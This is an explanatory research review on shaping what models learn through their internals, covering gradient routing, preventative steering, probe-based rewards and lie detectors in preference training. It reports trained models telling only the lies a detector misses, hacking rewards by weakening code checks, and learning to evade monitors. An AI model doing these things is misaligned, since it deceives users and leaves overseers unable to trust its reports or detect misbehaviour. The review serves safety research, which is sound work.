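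Critics worry that training on a model's internals will make the tools for auditing it unreliable. Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools in training and reserving more thorough ones for testing, but says this solution is still hypothetical. So far its techniques handle relatively simple behaviours, and its essay reports no results for the pirate text.

### Why deleting part of the update fails

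The obvious way to block a lesson is to remove it from the gradient. If *g* is the gradient at some layer and *v* is the direction for pirate speech, with length one, the developer would train with

*g′* = *g* − (*g* · *v*)*v*.

Goodfire says that this fails because the model learns to express the concept another way. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, then had a language model score the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. After one pass through the data, ordinary training gave a score of 90.0, and removing the evil direction from the gradient at every layer and token gave 89.6. Forcing that part of the gradient to point away from evil gave 0.5, so the direction matters, but continuing this beyond one pass made the model incoherent.

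The removal may have changed so little because the gradient's cosine similarity with the evil direction averaged only 0.012 before training, so most of the gradient's effect probably remained. The training answers were also still malicious, so the model had to learn to write malicious text to reproduce them.

Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes when a block can work. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a low loss, so if the model can fit the data only by getting around the block, the block has to be very robust. If another solution fits almost as well, the block only has to outweigh the unwanted solution's small advantage.

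Suppose a model trained on insecure code could reach a loss of 1.00 by becoming malicious in general, or 1.02 by learning a narrow habit of writing insecure code. A block that adds 0.05 to the first loss gives the narrow habit the lower loss. On the pirate text, the loss might be 1.00 for pirate speech and 3.00 for plain English. The model would then still learn pirate speech if a block added 0.05, and it could avoid even that increase by encoding pirate speech along another direction. Developers rarely know these losses in advance, so they usually have to test whether a block is strong enough.

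### Removing the concept while the model trains

In *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer finds one or more directions for an unwanted concept and projects them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. If a change to the earlier weights only strengthened the concept along those directions, the projection would cancel its effect. The change could not lower the loss, so gradient descent would not favor it. The method relies on the data allowing a solution that doesn't use the concept. After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model normally.

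CAFT blocks more than the gradient edit, which still lets later layers use the concept to predict the training text. Under CAFT, those layers have to predict the text without the concept. They can do so for insecure code by learning the narrow habit, but for the pirate text they would have to reconstruct pirate speech from whatever the projection left behind.

Nanda, who worked on the CAFT paper, says exploiting an alternative solution "seems to somewhat work" there. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the method with others in nine setups, each with data that taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on reckless extreme-sports advice translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that narrow training can cause.

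On average, CAFT balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one less well than the leading methods, but better than a KL penalty on unrelated text, which came last. Results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals were wide. Nanda's condition may explain part of CAFT's poor average, because some of the training answers were themselves sycophantic or hateful, and a model could not fit them closely without learning the unwanted trait.

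### Supplying the concept from outside

When fine-tuning data would teach a model an unwanted trait, developers can use *preventative steering*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. This method adds the trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Adding the same direction to a finished model would bring out the trait, but during training it supplies part of the change that the weights would otherwise have to learn.

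Suppose a single number measures how strongly the activations express pirate speech. The number starts at 1, and the value that best fits the training text is 6. If the loss is half the squared distance from 6, gradient descent pushes the number up by an amount equal to the remaining gap.

| Added during training | Total at the start | Initial push | Model's own value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
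| 0 | 1 | +5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | −3 | −2 |

Adding 5 fills the gap, so the weights learn no pirate speech. Adding 8 overshoots, so training lowers the model's own value. Once the developer removes the vector, the model will talk less like a pirate than it did before training. Training can still improve its mathematics.

Grant and colleagues observed this reversal in a real model. Ordinary training on the malicious answers initially pushed the activations towards evil, and adding enough of the evil vector reversed that push. The same happened for "evil" in three other models and for four other traits in the first model, including pirate speech. With a random vector of the same length, the model retained 98% of the evil score it would have had without protection. The evil vector therefore does more than mark the training examples as a special case.

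A model can learn a trait through routes that the example with one number leaves out. Grant and colleagues found that the push along the evil direction disappeared at a steering strength between 0.5 and 0.75, but training at a strength of 1 still produced an evil score of 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and 2.8 at 9. Reversing the push did not always help much. With a vector for hallucination (stating invented facts), the push reversed strongly, but the model's hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

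Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe steering of this kind as "explaining away" a concept, and derive it from the mathematics of preference training. The best solution there multiplies the original probability of an answer by *e*^(*r*/*k*), where *r* is the reward and *k* is the weight on the KL penalty. If *r* is the sum of one term for mathematics and another for pirate speech, then

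*e*^(*r*/*k*) = *e*^(mathematics/*k*) × *e*^(pirate speech/*k*).

If the added vector already raises the probability of pirate answers by the second factor, training only has to change the weights enough to supply the first. The derivation assumes that the rewarded properties are statistically independent, which is doubtful when they always occur together. Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by planting five traits, including formality and overconfidence, in 5% of a Llama model's training data. Steering during preference training substantially reduced the traits.

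Explaining away should also lower the loss on the training examples, because the vector accounts for part of them. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, adding a small amount of the evil vector did lower the loss. But at a strength of 2, the loss was higher than with no vector (3.97 versus 3.70), and the protection was better. The stronger setting seems to work by overshooting, as in the last row of the table.

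### Keeping the wanted lesson

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a more ordinary problem. A model learning facts from after its training cutoff has to state things it would previously have been uncertain about, so it may learn to make confident claims in general rather than just the facts. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more.

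Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level while keeping accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Steering the finished model away from hallucination reduced it equally well but cut accuracy on those facts to 37%. It also lowered general-knowledge scores on MMLU, which preventative steering preserved.

Steering can impair other learning more. Grant and colleagues wrote all their malicious answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned this harmless habit. A steering strength of 2 cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of capital letters also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated evil but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, preventative steering cut a pirate-speech score from 95.2 to 2.5, but this does not show that a model could learn mathematics from pirate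 text while avoiding the style.

Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to either the wanted or the unwanted lesson. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured refusals in three models. After fine-tuning on hallucinated answers, one Qwen model complied with 72.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. Preventative steering against hallucination cut this to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated heavily. Much of this drop may have come from counteracting damage done by the hallucination data.

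Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In a larger Qwen model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test and did not change on another. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests, so a developer who checked only general knowledge and the targeted trait would have missed these shifts. Each result came from a single training run.

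A developer can also use *inoculation prompting*, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards. This fails when no prompt can bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a small trained module, an *inoculation adapter*. They train it on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, attach it while a second module learns the task, and then discard it. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model did not know. With the adapter, the model learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher, whereas with prompting it learned both. Prompting also left more hidden triggers, so instructions that resembled or even negated the training prompt could bring the trait back after training.

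### Sending updates to a removable part

*Gradient routing* lets the model learn something unwanted, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply gradients by masks that depend on the training example. A mask of 1 lets an update through, and 0 blocks it. If the masks let labelled examples of pirate speech update only a reserved group of units, the rest of the network does not learn from those examples. The reserved units still help compute the output, so the model can fit the pirate text without having to get around a constraint.

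The reserved units often come to represent related concepts too. Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model and sent updates from the word "California" to one number in its activations. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, although the researchers had not sent their updates there. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

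Deleting units can damage the rest of the model. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and deleted the units that had learned from them. The loss rose more on ordinary text than on virology text. They then trained the model a little more on ordinary text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples. Afterwards, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Some of the removal therefore lasted, and it extended beyond the 20 words.

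### When labels are incomplete

A developer who filters the training data has to find every harmful example, because the model will learn from any that remain. Gradient routing can still work when some harmful examples are unlabelled, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. The reserved units first learn from the labelled examples. When an unlabelled example of the same kind appears, those units are already active and help to predict it, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In the example with one number, if the reserved units already supply 5 of the 6 that the pirate text requires, an unlabelled example trains the other weights to supply only 1.

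Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests from a model trained on children's stories. When they labelled only some of the relevant stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories, but it also reduced performance on other stories. Another design, which kept labelled and unlabelled stories in separate modules, worked only with complete labels. This result supports the absorption account, because the module for labelled stories was inactive on unlabelled ones and so could not help predict them.

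In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its Spanish after leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Once they deleted the reserved units, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, though it had seen 144 million unlabelled ones. This leakage is about 0.7%, whereas filtering would leak 100% by the same measure. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, and the unlabelled text was chosen at random.

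They also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from an existing classifier. Routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, though reaching that performance took about 5% more computation. Recovering it after routing took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task.

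A detector that always misses the same kind of bad behaviour is a harder problem, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit what the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, address this by adding two modules, one to keep and one to delete. Flagged answers update only the module to be deleted, while unflagged answers update both. The detector never changes the reward, so the model doesn't earn more reward by evading it.

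They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by making the check trivial, which the detector caught, or by removing one of the rules, which the detector missed. When they penalised detected cheating, the model switched to removing rules, which it did in about 26% of its answers. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after they deleted the second module, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model with the same design but no routing still cheated about 22% of the time.

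This is an impressive result, but not a strong test of absorption. The model had already found a detected form of cheating that earned full reward, so it had little reason to explore the others. Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment avoids this problem because its examples were fixed in advance. They trained Qwen3-32B on coding attempts, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When instructed to cheat, the model never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, almost every method kept the cheating rate below about 5%, so routing had no clear advantage. They trained one model per method, and the labels were again missing at random.

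Routing still depends on the labelled examples teaching the reserved part something general. If that part learns only to recognise trivial checks, it will not absorb other forms of cheating. The reserved part may also absorb skills the developer wants to keep, since unflagged answers update both modules. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested Ward and colleagues' method on the extreme sports data and flagged every harmful example. On Qwen and Gemma models, deleting the second module left less of the wanted trait than the paper's own method did, probably because the flagged examples had taught both traits. The same problem would arise if every mathematics example were in pirate speech, because routing by example would send the mathematics to the part that the developer will delete.

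## Using concept detectors as a training signal

The detector in Ward and colleagues' experiments determined which weights an answer could update but never changed the reward. Developers can also use a detector to help set the reward. A probe can check millions of answers with little compute, whereas a person may have to look up whether an answer is true. But the model may learn to fool the detector instead of behaving better, and the developer then loses a way of noticing bad behaviour.

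### Three ways to connect a detector to training

The size of this risk depends on how the detector's verdict reaches the model's weights.

The most direct way to train on a detector is to add its score to the loss and differentiate through it. Gradient descent then computes how the activations should change to lower the score. In the earlier example, activations have two numbers, the detector's direction is *v* = (0.8, 0.6), and scores above 3.9 trigger an alarm. A deceptive answer at (6, 2) scores 6.0. Moving its activations 2.5 units against *v* puts them at (4, 0.5), where the score is 3.5 and no longer triggers the alarm, even if the model still writes the same lie. No other change of that size lowers the score as much, so the detector's term in the loss pushes the activations in this direction.

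A developer can instead use the detector's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The detector scores each answer the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score doesn't show how the activations should change, so training can reinforce an answer that fools the detector only after the model happens to produce one. The developer can further reduce the opportunity to fool the detector by running it on a frozen copy of the model. The copy reads the answer and computes its own activations, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing something different.

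In the least direct design, the detector only determines who labels an example. Answers that it flags go to a careful reviewer, the others go to a cheaper one, and the assistant trains on the resulting preferences as usual. The detector's output affects the assistant only through the labels and the reward model trained on them. The assistant can learn to fool the detector only if the reward model has first learned from the labels which lies tend to go undetected.

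### Lie detectors in preference labelling

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests the labelling design, which it calls SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors). It assumes that cheap labellers believe plausible lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise lies but cannot check everything. The expensive labellers therefore judge a small sample, 5% of the data in most experiments. The developer trains a lie detector on that sample, and the expensive labellers then review only what it flags.

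DolusChat, the dataset built for these experiments, has about 65,000 examples written by frontier language models. Each example has a list of facts, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a glitch has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident. The deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app is up 12%.

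The detector was a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its threshold sets a trade-off between missed lies and false alarms. When Cundy and Gleave raised the share of truthful answers it flagged from 0 to 25%, its *detection rate* (the share of lies it caught) rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

A formula stood in for the labellers. It gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, then turned the differences into preferences with the σ function used for reward models:

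chance that an undetected lie beats the truth = σ(2 − 1) = 73%

chance that a detected lie beats the truth = σ(−1 − 1) = 12%.

Suppose the detector catches a fraction *d* of all lies, however the assistant words them. The average lie then beats the truth with probability

0.73(1 − *d*) + 0.12*d*,

which drops below one half once *d* passes about 38%. If the developer counts average reward instead of wins, lying stops paying even earlier, at 33%, where 2 − 3*d* equals the reward of 1 for the truth. By either measure, a detector that caught four lies in ten would seem to be good enough.

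That calculation assumes that the assistant cannot choose which lies to tell. At a detection rate of 90%, lies chosen at random win only 18% of comparisons, but the 10% that the detector misses still win 73%. An assistant that told only those lies would receive more reward than an honest one. Cundy and Gleave say that SOLiD does not remove the incentive to lie, because the best strategy is still to tell lies that the detector misses.

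### Accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

Whether an assistant finds that strategy depends on the training algorithm. Cundy and Gleave compared two. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts the model directly on the labelled pairs. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the assistant write several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that a reward model scores above the group's average. When the detection rate was below about 70%, the models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of theirs at realistic detection rates.

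A detection rate of 70% is far above the break-even point of 38%, so the GRPO models had evidently learned which lies to tell. They could learn this because GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group. Suppose the assistant writes two truthful answers, one lie that the detector would catch and one that it would miss, and an accurate reward model scores them 1, 1, −1 and 2. Relative to the average of 0.75, the undetected lie gains 1.25, each truthful answer gains only 0.25, and the detected lie loses 1.75, so training favours the undetected lie most. If the detector would have caught both lies, the average would be 0 and only the truthful answers would gain.

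DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per prompt, so the assistant can't try out lies of its own during training. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, a model that lied as often as the labels favored the lie would lie about 23% of the time. Cundy and Gleave's DPO model, trained with such a detector, lied 15% of the time.

A better detector also gives the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Out of 1,000 pairs, a detector with a 70% detection rate misses 300 lies, about 219 of which are preferred. At 99%, it misses only 10, and about 7 are preferred, which may be too few for the reward model to learn what they have in common. Consistent with this, a more powerful reward model, trained on the true rewards, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate.

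The KL penalty keeps the assistant close to the reference model, and it mattered most when the detector was less accurate. At a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. The penalty presumably helps because the reference model is fairly honest. These experiments started from Llama models that Meta had already trained to be honest, and tying the assistant to a deceitful reference model would preserve the deceit. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports a similar result for a coding task whose reward included a detector score. A sufficiently strong KL penalty and a sufficiently large detector penalty together reliably produced honest models.

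Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, to prefer algorithms that explore less, and to keep a strong penalty for diverging from a reference model they trust. They also recommend monitoring the trained model with a method that was not used for the labelling.

### Larger models

It was unclear whether these results would hold for larger models. Larger models' activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, which improves detectors, but their reward models also need fewer examples to learn what a labeller fails to notice. Cundy and Gleave had found no clear trend among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the experiment to models with up to 405 billion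 parameters. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

At a detection rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier decline. The Llama trend is reliable only at detection rates of 80% and above, and the result for the largest model is based on few training runs.

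The detector's 99% detection rate is for the prewritten lies in the dataset, while the 14% figure comes from lies the trained model wrote itself, so the two aren't directly comparable. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for this measurement than for training. They counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, so the more sensitive training threshold would probably have flagged some of the lies that make up the 14%.

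Better detection explains only part of the improvement with scale. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models preferred undetected lies to honest answers more strongly than smaller ones did. But the larger assistants lied less before reinforcement learning began, when they had only been trained to imitate the preferred answers, and this offset the reward models' preference. In most sets of experiments, the honesty of this starting point and the reward model's preference had effects of similar size on the final rate of deception. The scaling result is therefore encouraging for the procedure as a whole, but part of the improvement would disappear if a developer started from a large model that lied readily.

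### The cost of false alarms

Every honest answer the detector flags takes up an expensive labeller's time. In their June 2026 summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give false-alarm rates for detectors set to catch 90% of lies. They trained some detectors on DolusChat itself and others on two outside datasets: MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they know, and TrueFalseFacts, which contains 612 simple statements.

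| Model | Detector's training data | Honest answers flagged | Reviews per 1,000 honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 3 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 37 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 140 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 19 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 430 to 670 |

The transferred detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the DolusChat detector did, so a developer who looked only at the finished model would see little wrong with them. But they make reviewers read more answers to find the lies, which matters more when lies are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are lies and each detector catches 9 of them. With the DolusChat detector for Llama, the reviewer reads about 12 answers to find those 9. With TrueFalseFacts, the reviewer reads about 148. With MASK on Qwen, the reviewer reads at least 435, so it might be simpler to review all 1,000.

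The same problem can arise within one dataset if the detector and the assistant learn from text by different writers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on answers by frontier models and then applied it to answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own answers mostly solved this, but a developer then needs labelled lies from the model they are about to train.

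A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, omits the reviewer and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. At detection rates of 90% and above, it produced about as much undetected deception as the full method, roughly 10% to 20%. However, false alarms now corrupt the labels as well as waste budget. If the detector flags an honest answer and misses the lie paired with it, the lie is labeled as preferred with probability σ(2 − (−1)), or about 95%.

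Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the less resource-intensive variant did no worse even with a transferred detector that flagged up to about half of honest answers, but they still warn in their summary that this variant depends on a low false-alarm rate. The warning seems wise because they measured only deception, so an assistant that avoided lies would have scored well even if it also avoided the kinds of honest answer the detector flagged.

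DolusChat is an easy test in that its lies contradict facts in the prompt, so another language model could catch them by reading the conversation. Reading activations would be most valuable for lies that can't be detected from the text, but neither study tested those. Every comparison was also between a truthful answer and a lie, whereas most real comparisons are between two honest answers of different quality.

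### Rewarding a model with its own features

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the company behind intentional design, used probe scores directly as a reward in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking such claims properly requires a strong model with web search, and reinforcement learning needs a great many checks. They therefore paid for one round of checks by Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce its verdicts.

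The system has four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer as Gemma writes it, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt tells Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. The remaining two probes grade the retractions and corrections. In training, the reward is the grade multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, so a correction that reads well but fixes nothing gets little reward.

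During training, the grading probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Goodfire says it chose this setup so that the model would learn to write text that scores well, rather than produce activations that distort the probe's score. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

The headline result was 58% fewer hallucinated claims, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running when people use the model.

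| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Untrained model with probes and inserted corrections | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, inserted corrections and the best of 32 attempts at each | 58% |

Of the 58 percentage points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 come from the model correcting or retracting false claims. The remaining 35 come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after a correction, partly because it no longer builds on the earlier mistake and perhaps because the correction makes it more cautious.

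The measured benefit of training depends on whether the probes are running. The trained weights alone give the 10%. With the probes running, training raises the figure from 31% to 58%, although a little of that gain comes from choosing among 32 attempts. Training therefore did more to teach Gemma to correct invented claims than to stop it from making them.

On its own, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from claiming less. Its scores on standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. With the run-time system, the model properly corrected or retracted only about a third of its false claims, because the probes caught 56% of them and the model dealt properly with 58% of those. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were not hallucinations.

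Goodfire also reports that the grading probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, and takes this as evidence that changing behaviour was easier for the model than changing its representations. The finding is useful in practice because developers need to run only one model. It is weaker evidence about whether models learn to fool probes, because the probes ran on a frozen copy during training, so the model gained no reward for changing its activations. Gemini's judgements of the final answers, made with web search, are a more relevant check. But the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, so any systematic errors by Gemini could have affected both training and evaluation.

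*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* describes a reward computed from the hidden states of the model being trained, rather than those of a frozen copy. Before reinforcement learning, it uses labelled examples to separate safe reasoning, unsafe reasoning and reasoning that needs further review into three regions of activation space. The reward then has three terms. The first is an internal safety score, which measures how close the reasoning lies to the safe region and how far it lies from the unsafe one. The second is an external score, a separate judge's rating of how safe the answer is. The third rewards agreement between the two scores.

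On two small reasoning models, the method improved the safety of reasoning by an average of 82.1% and of final answers by 89.6%. The paper also proves, under assumptions it calls mild, that the agreement term rules out stable solutions in which unsafe reasoning precedes a safe answer. In practice, this guarantee can be no more reliable than the internal safety score, which the model may learn to raise without becoming safer.

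### Rewards that rose without the intended result

Other experiments from 2026 were less successful. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes in the reward. In one, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for the number of facts, the proportion that were true, and overall quality. It learned to add many invented facts, because the reward it gained for detail outweighed the reward it lost for inaccuracy.

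In their simplest form, neither a probe nor a language-model judge prevented hallucination. After Wong and colleagues improved both set-ups, the judge reduced hallucination by 86%, enough to suppress it fully, but the probe reduced it by only 9%. The probe had caught 68% of bad answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

This result need not contradict Goodfire's, because the two tasks tested the probes differently. In the biography task, the rest of the reward encouraged the model to invent things, and the probe had to counteract that incentive, which was absent from Goodfire's task. Goodfire also trained its probes on the kinds of claims and corrections they would later grade, while Wong and colleagues deliberately trained theirs on other data, as a developer who had not foreseen the loophole would have to.

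Probes did better in a medical chat task, where the loophole was agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved probe and the improved judge each brought this sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by about 1% with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

Wong and colleagues' coding task directly tests the break-even calculation. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, which left no pattern for a model to exploit. With a 90% accurate monitor, a cheat earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if it didn't, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, even though the model solved only about a third of the problems. Honest attempts earned more on average, and these monitors worked. Real monitors that were at least as accurate before training did no better than artificial ones with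 70% or 90% accuracy, and often did worse. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, and accuracy measured before training doesn't show how easily a model can find those patterns.

The developer can also choose how strongly the monitor affects training. Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged answers with *screening*, which drops them from training. In general, stronger signals from a monitor suppressed more cheating but also made models more likely to learn to evade it. With probes, screening prevented one form of evasion but not all of it. Easier training problems helped regardless of the monitor. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones, presumably because models can more often earn the reward honestly on easy problems.

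A reward based on internal features can also fail when the model cannot adapt to it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) studied a robot-control model called Octo in simulation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some sparse autoencoder features tracked the phases of a task and were associated with success in a small pilot. The study then generated several candidate movements at each step and picked the one with the highest feature score, without training the model.

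The scores rose well above those of random choices, but the robot completed the task in only one of four trials. Choosing candidates at random, or by the scores of random features, also succeeded in one of four, while Octo's ordinary method succeeded in all four. Four trials can't establish much about the size of the effect, but they illustrate how a feature could accompany success without causing it. Rewarding a model for activating a "careful" feature could fail in the same way.

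### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Many safety researchers think that developers should not use concept detectors as a training signal at all. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two of the best-known warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly improves a model's thoughts and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule against what he called the Most Forbidden Technique. He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools they use to examine that process. People use those tools to learn that a model is misbehaving,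 so in his view training on them destroys the information where it matters most.

Byrnes agrees with both about language models, unless some future tool is thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but argues that the objection does not apply to every learning system. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must be turning their beliefs into reward. If the objection were universal, people should quickly learn to believe whatever felt best. Byrnes explains that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates beliefs to predict the world better, while reward changes what a person wants. The reward signal depends on beliefs but does not directly change them.

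Byrnes later added a correction. Suppose a system already has two plans for deceiving, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. Reward will not create the second plan, but will make it more common if the system happens to try it. This happened with the GRPO models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Byrnes still considers the separated design less obviously doomed, and describes it as worth studying rather than as a solution.

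A language model has no such division, since the same weights hold both its knowledge and its behavioral tendencies. One reader suggested using gradient routing so that rewards from internal detectors update only the weights responsible for desires, but admitted that nobody knows whether such weights exist. Goodfire achieves part of the separation more simply, by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. The rewards never change that copy, so the probes cannot degrade. The trained model can still learn to produce text that the probes misjudge, as in Byrnes's correction.

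In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that research on this subject should not be taboo. He says that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether activations become less reliable than outputs under this pressure is an empirical question. Training on activations might also let developers target goals they can't specify through outputs, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. He argues that developers need research to decide whether to use these methods on their most advanced models, but does not claim that they should use them.

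He also worries more about refitting the probe during training than about training against a fixed one. If the model learns to get past a fixed probe, a new probe fitted afterwards may still work. But if the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, training keeps changing the model until the concept is no longer easy to probe at all. He expects developers to be tempted to refit because it would probably make the training more effective.

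One commenter replying to Nanda doubted that using a probe as a reward is safer than differentiating through it. They guessed that differentiating through a probe would defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might produce changes that defeat others too. A later comment in the thread pointed out that a reward model with a linear output layer is already a probe on a language model's last layer, and that years of training with such reward models have not obviously ruined interpretability. Neither point is conclusive, but the second makes an absolute ban on training with probes harder to justify.

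### Keeping a detector out of training

The critics' most practical argument is that training on a model's activations could leave a developer with no reliable way to check the model's internals. If a model's outputs are bad, the developer can look at its written reasoning, and if the reasoning is unreliable, at its activations. But if the developer has also trained on the activations and the detectors stop flagging problems, the model may have improved or may have become harder to read, and there is nothing further inside the model to show which. A *held-out detector*, one not used in training, is meant to fill that gap.

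Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 answers are lies, and detectors A and B each flag 270 of them. The developer trains the model with A until A flags only 10 answers. If B still flags 250, the model has learned to evade A. If B also flags about 10, the model has probably become more honest, provided B does not miss the same lies as A.

That condition can easily fail. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% over the first three runs. The accuracy of three other language-model judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. All four judges read the same text with the same instructions, so keeping three of them out of training made them only slightly more independent. A better held-out check would use a different kind of evidence, such as using a judge with web search to check a probe.

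Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted a new probe to the trained models' activations and found the same rates of undetected deception, within the variation between runs. This counts against the worry that training had hidden lies from the original probe while leaving them easy for a new one to detect. It can't rule out lies that every linear probe would miss.

Nanda replies to the critics that training against one probe need not make all of a model's internals useless for monitoring. If linear probes stop working, more flexible probes or tools that translate activations into text might still work, and a probe for one concept might still work after training against a probe for another. He also doubts that current tools are good enough to justify forgoing this training to protect them, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. The critics respond that this misplaces the burden of proof.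 They expect AI companies to adopt any technique that seems to fix reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, and showing this requires a held-out detector that people have reason to trust.

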